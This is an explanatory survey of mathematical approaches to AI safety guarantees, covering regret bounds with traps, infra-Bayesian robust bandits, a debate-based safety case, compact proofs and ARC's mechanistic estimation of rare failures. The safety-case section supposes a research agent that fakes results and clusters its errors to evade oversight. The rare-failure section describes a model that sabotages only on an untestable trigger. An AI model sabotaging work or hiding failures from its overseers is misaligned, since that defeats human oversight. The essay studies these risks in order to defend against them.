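In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, theorists usually compare the learner with what the best policy would have earned had it acted from the start. By this stricter definition, low regret can be impossible. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, describes two environments that show why in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In the first, action A leads to a state that pays 1 per round forever, and action B leads to a state that pays 0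 forever. In the second environment the two actions are swapped. (The rewards of 0 and 1 are for illustration.)

The learner does not know beforehand which environment it is in. If it chooses A first with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. The larger of these is at least T/2, so no learner can keep its expected regret below half a point per round in both. If the choice were reversible, the learner could try A once, switch if necessary, and lose about 1 point in total.

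Kosoy calls such irreversible transitions traps. Regret bounds for reinforcement learning usually rule them out by assuming that the learner can reach every state from every other. This assumption is awkward for AI safety because it excludes deaths and leaked secrets. Other agents also create traps because they have memories. For example, a person who has been deceived by an AI system may never trust it again.

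A Bayesian agent can still plan when there are traps, by giving each environment a prior probability and choosing the plan that is best on average. But this doesn't guarantee that the plan will do well in the environment the agent is actually in. With traps, even approximating the best plan is also NP-hard when there are only a few environments and all of them are fully deterministic.

Another approach, which Kosoy calls expanding the safety envelope, starts from actions that people already know to be safe. Suppose a patient has none of the drug in the blood, a dose D raises the concentration to a peak of κD, and the ceiling is 1. The clinicians know only that κ is between 0.5 and 2. A first dose of 0.4 is safe because the peak is at most 0.8. If the measured peak is 0.32, κ is 0.8, so the clinicians know that doses of up to 1.25 are safe for this patient. The guarantee compares the learner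 only with policies that it could discover to be safe in this way. With a richer set of hypotheses, one cautious measurement is rarely enough to establish which other actions are safe, and Kosoy expects such discoveries to be approximate at best.

An environment without traps can still be slow to learn. For example, a terminal might give no reward until the learner enters the right 20-bit password, and reset after each wrong attempt. This environment takes only a little over 20 bits to describe, but finding the password takes about 500,000 guesses on average, or some 10 million key presses. So any regret bound based only on the environment's complexity and the time it takes to get from one state to another must grow steeply with at least one of them.

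### Why Kosoy starts with learning guarantees

The learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned within a stated model, or at least form well-supported conjectures. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof shows that a system is secure if certain assumptions hold, such as that users choose passwords that are hard to guess.

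Kosoy puts guarantees about learning before guarantees about safety for two reasons. First, an AI that learns people's goals from data is safe only if it infers the right goals, and proving that it will requires being able to state what the algorithm infers from which data. Second, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour, so "what this person values" needs a narrower definition. She expects it to be something like the utility function that the person pursues with a strong performance guarantee, in which case defining human values formally requires a theory of what efficient learners can achieve.

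This approach relies on definitions that may not prove useful, but it explains why so much of the programme is research that sounds remote from safety, such as regret bounds for slot-machine problems.

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. No regret bound holds for it either, because some of those programs contain traps. AIXI also assumes that one of the programs is exactly right, which learning theorists call realisability.

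### Environments outside the learner's hypotheses

Realisability is implausible for an agent in the real world, because the world contains other agents at least as complicated as it is. If Alice models Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version of this problem for learners in a game. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may lie outside that class, in which case at least one of the two players faces an opponent their hypotheses exclude.

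A Bayesian learner can then become confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, but the learner considers only two hypotheses: that the outcomes are independent draws with a 40% chance of a 1, or that they are independent draws with a 70% chance. After 1,000 rounds it favours the first by odds of about 10²⁹ to one. It still predicts a 40% chance of a 1 in every round, even though each outcome determines the next.

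The usual remedy, agnostic learning, drops the assumption and requires the learner only to match the best policy in some class. Multiplicative weights is an example. But Kosoy and Pathak point out that agnostic learning often needs too much computation even for ordinary classification, and usually needs too much data for reinforcement learning.

Kosoy's alternative is to let each hypothesis be incomplete. In a robust bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option x, called an arm after the levers of slot machines. A hypothesis h assigns each arm a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes, and in every round an adversary may pick any distribution in the set. The value of an arm is the expected reward that it guarantees, and the value of the hypothesis is the best such guarantee:

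V_h = max over x of ( min over P in h(x) of E_P(r) )

Regret is then TV_h, for the true hypothesis h, minus the learner's expected total reward. Suppose arm A pays 1 with a probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5. The guaranteed expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, so V_h is 0.5. Always playing B gives zero regret, even if A would pay 1 with probability 0.9 in every round. A learner can therefore have low regret without exploiting good luck, but low regret still guarantees a minimum average reward. That seems the right priority for a safety guarantee.

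This approach belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that a single probability distribution cannot represent. The theory also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the closed box average $990,000, and those who take both average $11,000. Kosoy treats the problem as an example of an environment too complex to simulate, because the environment contains a simulation of the agent.

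### Results up to 2026

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved upper and lower regret bounds for a large class of these problems, but did not determine when a suitable algorithm can run efficiently. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the bounds to a broader framework that includes reinforcement learning with few states, again without an efficient algorithm.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient case in October 2026. In their setting, the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and the true hypothesis is an unknown set of linear equations linking each arm to its average outcome. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible and plays the arm with the best guaranteed reward according to this set. The set starts too small, so the guarantees are too optimistic at first. This does little harm, because either the arm's reward is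 about as high as the learner expected, or its outcomes fall outside the set and the learner enlarges the set.

In a simple version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds before checking. It makes only about ln n corrections, each costing at most n, and the other blocks cost about √n each. The total is about

n ln n + T/√n

The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes contradict the set strongly enough, which reduces the regret to order √T, or about 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement from their notes.

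The efficient case becomes NP-hard if the outcomes are lists of probabilities instead of points in a ball, or if the arms fill a general polytope (a solid with flat faces). In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first working agent of this kind. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of ways to evaluate an action, and chooses the action whose lowest evaluation is highest. In an environment with unquantifiable uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents, and it took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. But it handles only problems without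 a changing state, where one choice has no effect on the next and traps cannot arise.

### The search for compositional hypotheses

Even with the right definition of regret, the agenda needs hypotheses that are rich enough to describe the world and simple enough to plan with. The standard model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), a list of states with probabilities of moving between them. Learning or planning in a general MDP takes longer as the number of states grows. A room with 100 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states. But if the objects don't affect one another, we can describe the room as 100 separate processes with ten states each, or 1,000 states in all.

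Kosoy therefore wants a language for building hypotheses out of parts. The programs that AIXI uses are too powerful for this, since some run for an enormous time and some never stop. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations, which place independent processes side by side and nest fast processes inside slow ones. The best policy for a hypothesis can be computed in time polynomial in the length of its description. Proving regret bounds for hypotheses in this language was still future work in 2023. The same search led Kosoy to ambiguous online learning, in which a learner can predict several labels at once.

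These languages describe only worlds that divide cleanly into parts. It is an empirical question whether the real world does so closely enough, and the success of deep learning is the main evidence that it roughly does. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy notes that for arbitrary data no efficient algorithm can train a network to the right answer, even when the network could represent it exactly. Training works anyway for text, sound and images, so the world must have some general property that helps, which she suspects is compositionality.

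In the same interview, Kosoy says that no good mathematical theory of deep learning exists, and describes three ways her own theory could still be useful. Researchers might eventually find a theory of deep learning and connect the two. They might design new algorithms that come with proofs, and use those in place of deep learning. Or they might prove an idealised agent safe and build a practical one by analogy, as engineers did when they based deep Q-learning, a method for training networks to act, on an older algorithm with known guarantees. The third route would not satisfy a verifier, because the analogy would not prove the practical agent safe. The efficient results so far concern linear problems on balls, and none applies to a transformer.

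### A safety case based on debate

UK AISI has tried to apply learning theory to systems closer to current ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

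The agent trains through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. A complete examination would follow every branch of the tree of arguments and counterarguments. If each claim rests on three others and the tree is ten levels deep, it has 59,049 endpoints. A debate follows a single path through the tree and relies on two skilled opponents to pick one that reveals who is right.

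Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so nobody has to find the model's beliefs in its weights. But someone has to judge whether answers are correct, even on questions that people cannot easily check, which is why the debate is needed.

The safety case has four main claims, and each assumes something about training.

| Claim | What it assumes about training |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could gain much by changing its policy | Networks of realistic size can play this well, and gradient descent finds them in a realistic time |
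| In any such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | The reward favours correct answers: the judges are not systematically wrong, and a false argument cannot win because its flaw is too hard to find |
| The error rate does not rise above ε in use | Developers keep training the agent on its actual work, often enough to keep up with any changes |
| An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome | Further training does not make the agent so capable that a few errors are enough |

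The first claim is probably the furthest from any existing theorem. Buhl and colleagues support it by citing fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as tables, but they acknowledge that debate between networks is not such a game. UK AISI's alignment team concedes that learning theory guarantees a near-optimal result only for convex problems. The argument also needs evidence that training did not miss strategies that would have earned high reward, and Buhl and colleagues say no method yet provides it.

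A known obstacle to the second claim in earlier forms of debate is that a dishonest debater could quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest one exponentially long to find. The sketch relies on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. This requires the answer to be stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't alter it. On unstable questions the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful.

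### Low stakes and high stakes

The third and fourth claims use online learning. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. Following Paul Christiano, Buhl and colleagues state that with a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system over T decisions is of order

ρk√T

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this is 10,000 ignoring constants, or 0.01 per decision. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Here ρk is 10 and the total value is a million.

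Debate provides an imperfect objective, because the agent still errs in up to a fraction ε′ of cases. Buhl and colleagues account for this in a footnote by adding a second term, ρε′T, to the bound. With ε′ = 1%, this term is also 10,000 for a million decisions, but it grows in proportion to T. After 100 million decisions it is 1,000,000, while the first term is only 100,000. The bound therefore never falls below 0.01 per decision, however much the agent trains while in use.

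The bound is vacuous if even one decision could cause a very large loss. Suppose one of the million decisions could cause a loss of 1,000,000, as much as all the others combined. Then ρ is 1,000,000 and the first term alone is 10¹⁰, far more than the worst possible total loss of about 2,000,000. Retraining does not help, because it happens after the loss. This is the problem of traps again, and a regret bound avoids it only if someone shows separately that no such decision is available.

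Buhl and colleagues try to show this for their datacentre. They assume that successful sabotage takes Z bad actions within one run, and that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose Z is 5, each run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%. If errors were independent, about four runs in 1,000 would contain five or more. But UK AISI's alignment team warns that an advanced system might choose where its errors fall. A thousand runs contain about 1,000 errors, so the system could make five in each of 200 runs without changing its average error rate. A convincing safety case would therefore need a limit on errors in each run, or a Z far above the number of errors the error rate allows.

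In the sketch, a research paper leaves the datacentre only if it survives several separate debates. Repeating the debates helps less than it seems to, because a flaw that exploits a bias of the judges could get past every one of them. If each of five debates instead missed a given flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five would miss it in only one of every 100,000 papers that contained it.

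For high-stakes settings, where a single error could be disastrous, Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas. One is to debate many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, so that a bad candidate does no harm if the debate catches it. They say even this would not fully repair the fourth claim. They also think the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published the prover-estimator protocol, which was forthcoming when the sketch appeared. UK AISI cites it as showing that a property such as honesty holds in all but a fraction ε of cases, so a theorem now supports the second claim, subject to assumptions about stability and equilibrium. UK AISI lists the connection to actual training as open. It asks whether learning theory can detect that a model has stopped at a local minimum, how to keep the error rate at ε once the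 model is in use, and whether developers can restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

Regret bounds help more with distribution shift than with the other five requirements, because they hold without any assumption about where the data come from. However, a learner can incur large losses while it adapts, and the bounds fail where mistakes are permanent. Polynomial-time algorithms also meet the optimisation requirement for finite sets of policies and for linear robust bandits. Regret bounds only partly meet the computability requirement, because their constants are explicit for multiplicative weights but not for a debate between large networks.

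Regret bounds do not meet the selection requirement, because they limit a learner's losses without predicting which function it will have learned at any given time. Rare failures remain the largest gap for safety, because regret is a sum and can stay low despite one bad decision among a million good ones. Estimating how often a network fails on inputs that testing would almost never produce requires examining its weights, but regret bounds treat the learner as a black box. For the same reason, they contribute nothing to the structure requirement.

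## Proofs and estimates that use a network's internal structure

Examining a network's weights can reveal the algorithm it has learned, and knowing that algorithm can make a proof much shorter. If someone finds that a network computes x + ReLU(y − x), for example, one line of algebra proves that it outputs the larger of x and y for every pair of numbers.

### Proofs that follow the learned algorithm

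Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers. They aimed to prove a lower bound on the models' accuracy from the weights. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and was trained, from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs correctly.

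The researchers first worked out how one of the models finds the answer, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it gives a number smaller by one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. For the input 10, 20, 30, 40, nearly all the weight goes to 40. For 39, 39, 39, 40, only about 53% does, so inputs whose numbers are close together are the hard cases.

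Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on every related input that contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the original input. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The shortest proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest.

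| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but, to limit computation, can vary only two of the variables at once. Let f = 10y and g = −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising f and g separately gives −10.1, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g is smallest when y = 1. If we first subtract the average of g over z, which is −10y, from g and add it to f, the minimums become 0 for f and −0.1 for g, and the bound is exact. The trick works when g barely depends on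 z, and Gross and colleagues knew from their interpretation which parts of the network barely vary.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention depended more purely on the size of each number, so a more accurate interpretation tended to give a tighter bound.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that no interpretation explains. It looks like noise, but a proof has to cover the worst case. These transformers multiply matrices with an inner dimension of 32, so each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms. If every term has an error of 0.01 with a random sign, the sum is typically off by about 0.06, but a proof must allow for 0.32. The worst-case error is thus 5.7 times the typical error after one multiplication, and the ratio can reach about 180 after three. When Gross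 and colleagues simplified three of the matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network. A verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. An explanation scores higher when its bound is tighter and takes less computation. Loose bounds remain a problem in later work, including attempts to propagate bounds through whole blocks of BERT-tiny.

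The experiment supports the claim that structure can shorten proofs, since the 95.3% bound took about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. But the task was a toy one, and running every input was feasible. The researchers also found the structure by examining the trained network's weights, so they needed no theory of training.

### Failures too rare for testing

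Testing avoids worst-case assumptions but has a limit of its own. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, n random tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Ruling out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence requires that the probability of seeing no failures in n tests at rate p be at most 5%. So n must be at least (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p, which is three billion tests without a failure for a rate of one in a billion. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 billion. Even with a failure rate of one in a billion, a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail about once a day.

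Testers cannot produce some inputs, however many tests they run. Suppose a model sabotages its work only when the prompt contains the prime factors of a certain 600-digit number. If nobody can factor the number, nobody can write the prompt, so the model passes every test. The model is still dangerous if someone later finds the factors.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate failure rates from the network's structure instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. A detector marks an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling a catastrophe directly would then take about 10¹⁸ runs, while a few million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate rates. But if the three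 conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often multiply probabilities in this way without proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default for any two quantities with no known connection:

E(XY) ≈ E(X)E(Y)

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over x up to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs. But the two events aren't independent, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With this and smaller corrections, the prediction becomes about 8,250. The true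 count is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the estimate gives a good reason to expect it.

The same reasoning can also fail completely. It again predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore call these estimates defeasible, meaning that a newly noticed connection can overturn them.

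Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator always gives a number and revises it as arguments arrive, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, agree with proofs and not change when someone repeats an argument.

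Not every argument has to improve the estimate. Suppose the default guess is 100 and the true value is also 100, because one unnoticed connection adds 10 and another subtracts 10. An argument that reveals only one of them is valid but moves the estimate away from the true value.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC later chose a more concrete target, which is to do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about a network M with parameters θ and two inputs, a context c and a random part x. The order of the quantifiers matters:

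1. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
2. For every setting of the parameters θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ.
3. For every tolerance ε, G runs in the time that sampling needs for about 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
4. On average over contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling.

The last condition is

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ]

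One estimator must therefore work for every network of a given architecture, but each network can have its own explanation π. The context prevents π from simply containing the answer. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, so π has no room for all the answers and has to describe something more general.

ARC also requires G to be mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs are examined and all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, unless the explanation gave a reason for the other outputs to be 1. Such an estimate is useful if a model might behave well only on the inputs that people test.

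An explanation can sometimes let an estimator calculate exactly what sampling only approximates. In another example, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. Given an explanation showing that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would do only slightly better than sampling. For this reason, ARC conjectures that estimators can match sampling in every case, and hopes that they will do much better on highly structured networks.

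### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method, cumulant propagation, carries a description of a whole distribution through the network. Cumulants are statistics of increasing order. Those of order one are the means, and those of order two are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution is from normal, and are all zero for a normal distribution. The method keeps cumulants up to some order K:

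1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, approximate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
4. Repeat for every layer, and return the mean of the final output.

A small network shows the arithmetic for K = 2. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and its two hidden neurons receive

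z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁

Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, each neuron has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. If the network outputs 3ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), its expected output is 2 × 0.399 = 0.798. This calculation is exact apart from rounding, while an average over 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.015.

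A second hidden layer makes the result approximate. Suppose a neuron in that layer receives a = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Each ReLU passes on changes in its input half the time, so the method estimates the covariance of the two outputs as 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the true value is 0.18. The estimated variance of a is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15, or about 0.38. If a were normal, the mean of ReLU(a) would be 0.399 × √0.38, or about 0.25, but the true mean is about 0.18. The normal approximation is poor because 35% of inputs switch both neurons off, which makes a exactly 0.

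In a wide network with random weights, each neuron sums many weakly related terms, so its input is close to normal and the approximation improves with width. However, a neuron's variance does not shrink as the network widens. The shortcut used for covariances between neurons would give each ReLU a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, so the algorithm has to calculate variances separately.

### Results for wide random networks

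Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, analysed this method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks with every neuron connected to all those in the next layer. The weights are random, the inputs are normal, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights. For width n and a mean squared error of order ε², the running times are of order

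n²/ε² for sampling and n/ε² for cumulant propagation

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, sampling takes about 10¹² operations and cumulant propagation about 10⁹, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a tolerance ε² no larger than about 1/n². It also averages the error over random networks, so the estimate can be poor for some of them.

The experiments used ReLU, which the proof does not cover. At width 256, the best versions needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times fewer for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that kept cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The advantage in actual running time is smaller,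 and often disappears, because the code is not optimised.

The rare-event experiment replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. The computation used by cumulant propagation would allow 5,695 samples, which are of little use for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million. It remained more accurate than the alternatives down to about two in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero, so the advantage does not extend to a rate of one in a billion.

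The estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can also minimise them directly. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC eventually hopes to train models to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if none occurs during training.

### Trained networks

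ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimate as training changes the weights.

Training can make small components add up when they would mostly cancel in a random network. Suppose an output adds up 10,000 hidden neurons, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and divides the total by 100. Each neuron contains a component of size 0.01 that appears only in rare situations. If the signs are random, these components mostly cancel and change the output by about 0.01. If training has made every multiplier's sign match the sign of its component, they change the output by 1. An estimator that dropped the components because they were small would be accurate for the random network but badly wrong for the trained one.

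ARC has studied this problem in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Low-order cumulants are not enough, because training can make high-order ones the largest. ARC writes the function before the final activation as a polynomial whose coefficients come from the explanation. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on computing the sum, but its only complete algorithm was a brute-force one that works when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

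Very small trained networks are also difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some of them read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. An idealised version of it ends with two neurons that hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

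For x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 1, these are 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks x₁. In the trained model, the coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. A short calculation from the weights gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

ARC more or less understands a model with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's estimates of this model's accuracy are roughly as efficient as sampling. The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out, but 11 of its 16 hidden neurons are mostly densely connected. Testing the model on ten thousand random inputs would give its accuracy to within about 0.2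 percentage points. ARC could not turn its partial understanding of the model into an estimate that was competitive with sampling, and said that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

### Why the estimator needs an explanation

Unlike a proof, an estimate relies on the assumption that unexamined terms are unrelated. Training can make them related, so information about how training selected the weights can change the best estimate. The compiler objection is therefore weaker against ARC's approach than against using a theory of learning for proofs.

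ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle requires that every training algorithm T have an explaining algorithm E that uses the same random seed, takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and produces π. In practice, E would monitor training and record structure as it forms. If E took as long as T, training and explaining a model would cost developers twice as much as training alone.

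Obfuscation is one reason to analyse a network during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. One of ARC's researchers argues that if weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, so someone has to track the structure as it forms. This argument doesn't show that gradient descent scrambles anything.

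Some useful explanations also cannot be verified quickly. Suppose a training procedure tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest failure rate. If the rates follow a normal distribution, that network's rate will be almost five standard deviations above the average purely by chance. An explainer that had access to the search can report this, but the weights may contain no short evidence of it. ARC accepts such reports without verification, and estimates that checking them could multiply the running time by the number of parameters.

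A theory of training could specify what E should record. For a deep linear network, the solved equations give the strength of every learned pattern at any point in training, so an explanation could list the patterns. No such equations exist for transformers. ARC suggests that π could describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw, so that the methods for random networks would work again. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network could begin by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights.

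### Objections to relying on estimates

A heuristic estimate can be wrong even when it is made with high confidence, as happens with neighbouring primes, and it gives no limit on the error for the particular network being studied. In reply, ARC conjectures that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a structural reason that a better explanation could point out. Even if that is true, it is little help to a developer who has not found the reason. The ARC researcher concedes that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure on simple examples could be a "huge red flag".

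When gradient descent trains a model to lower an estimate of its risk, it can either make the model safer or find weights for which the estimate is too low. The estimator would have to stay accurate even though training can favor networks whose risk it underestimates.

Another weakness is that the theorem assumes normal inputs, while nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn the distribution from data, arguing that training may have shaped the model to look good to people but did not shape nature. Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. For example, if a failure occurs whenever a standard normal input exceeds 6, its probability is about 10⁻⁹. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger, the probability is more than five times as high. The fitted distribution is also irrelevant when an attacker chooses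 the inputs.

A formal definition of catastrophe is also necessary, and ARC says it has spent little time on that recently. But without an estimate, there may be no information at all, since worst-case bounds become useless when unexplained errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues suggest moving from worst-case proofs to heuristic guarantees. Estimates seem most useful for finding problems and comparing models, and much weaker as the only evidence that a system is safe.

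Mechanistic estimates address the requirement on rare failures more directly than any other approach here, but so far they meet it only for random networks and moderately small probabilities. They could help with distribution shift, because we can recalculate an estimate for any new input distribution that we can write down. Both compact proofs and estimates take the weights as given, so optimisation is not an obstacle. The computability requirement is met for wide random MLPs and toy transformers. The selection requirement is still unmet, because an explainer that follows the network through training records what training selects but does not predict it. Compact proofs meet the structure requirement for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. ARC's explanations might not meet it even if they worked. ARC expects them to be as large as the network and possibly as hard to read, and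 a good estimate of a failure rate need not reveal what the model represents as true.

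## Why the theory is hard to build

No approach so far can predict which function training will produce in a large network. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Theorems show that efficient training cannot learn some functions, so no correct theory can imply that training always succeeds. Theorists also lack definitions of natural data and learned features, which the theory would have to describe. The rest of the difficulty is unfinished work, because theorists have mostly studied the processes involved in training one at a time, while real training combines many of them.

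### Why gradients cannot find a hidden parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that is easy to state but hard for a network to learn. The input is a list of d bits, and the label is +1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of 1s, and −1 if it contains an odd number. With d = 3 and a hidden subset made up of the first and third positions, 101 gets +1 and 100 gets −1. Each of the 2^d possible subsets defines a different parity.

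Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on randomly chosen parities. The networks were wide enough to represent every parity exactly, but learning became harder as the input dimension d grew. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

They did not lack data. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the subset, so slightly more than 30 examples almost always determine it, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second. The problem lies in the gradient. For a network p with weights w, a target h and half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

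∇F_h(w) = E(p ∇p) − E(h ∇p)

The first term is the same for every target, so the gradient depends on the target h only through the second term, which measures how strongly h correlates with the network's derivatives.

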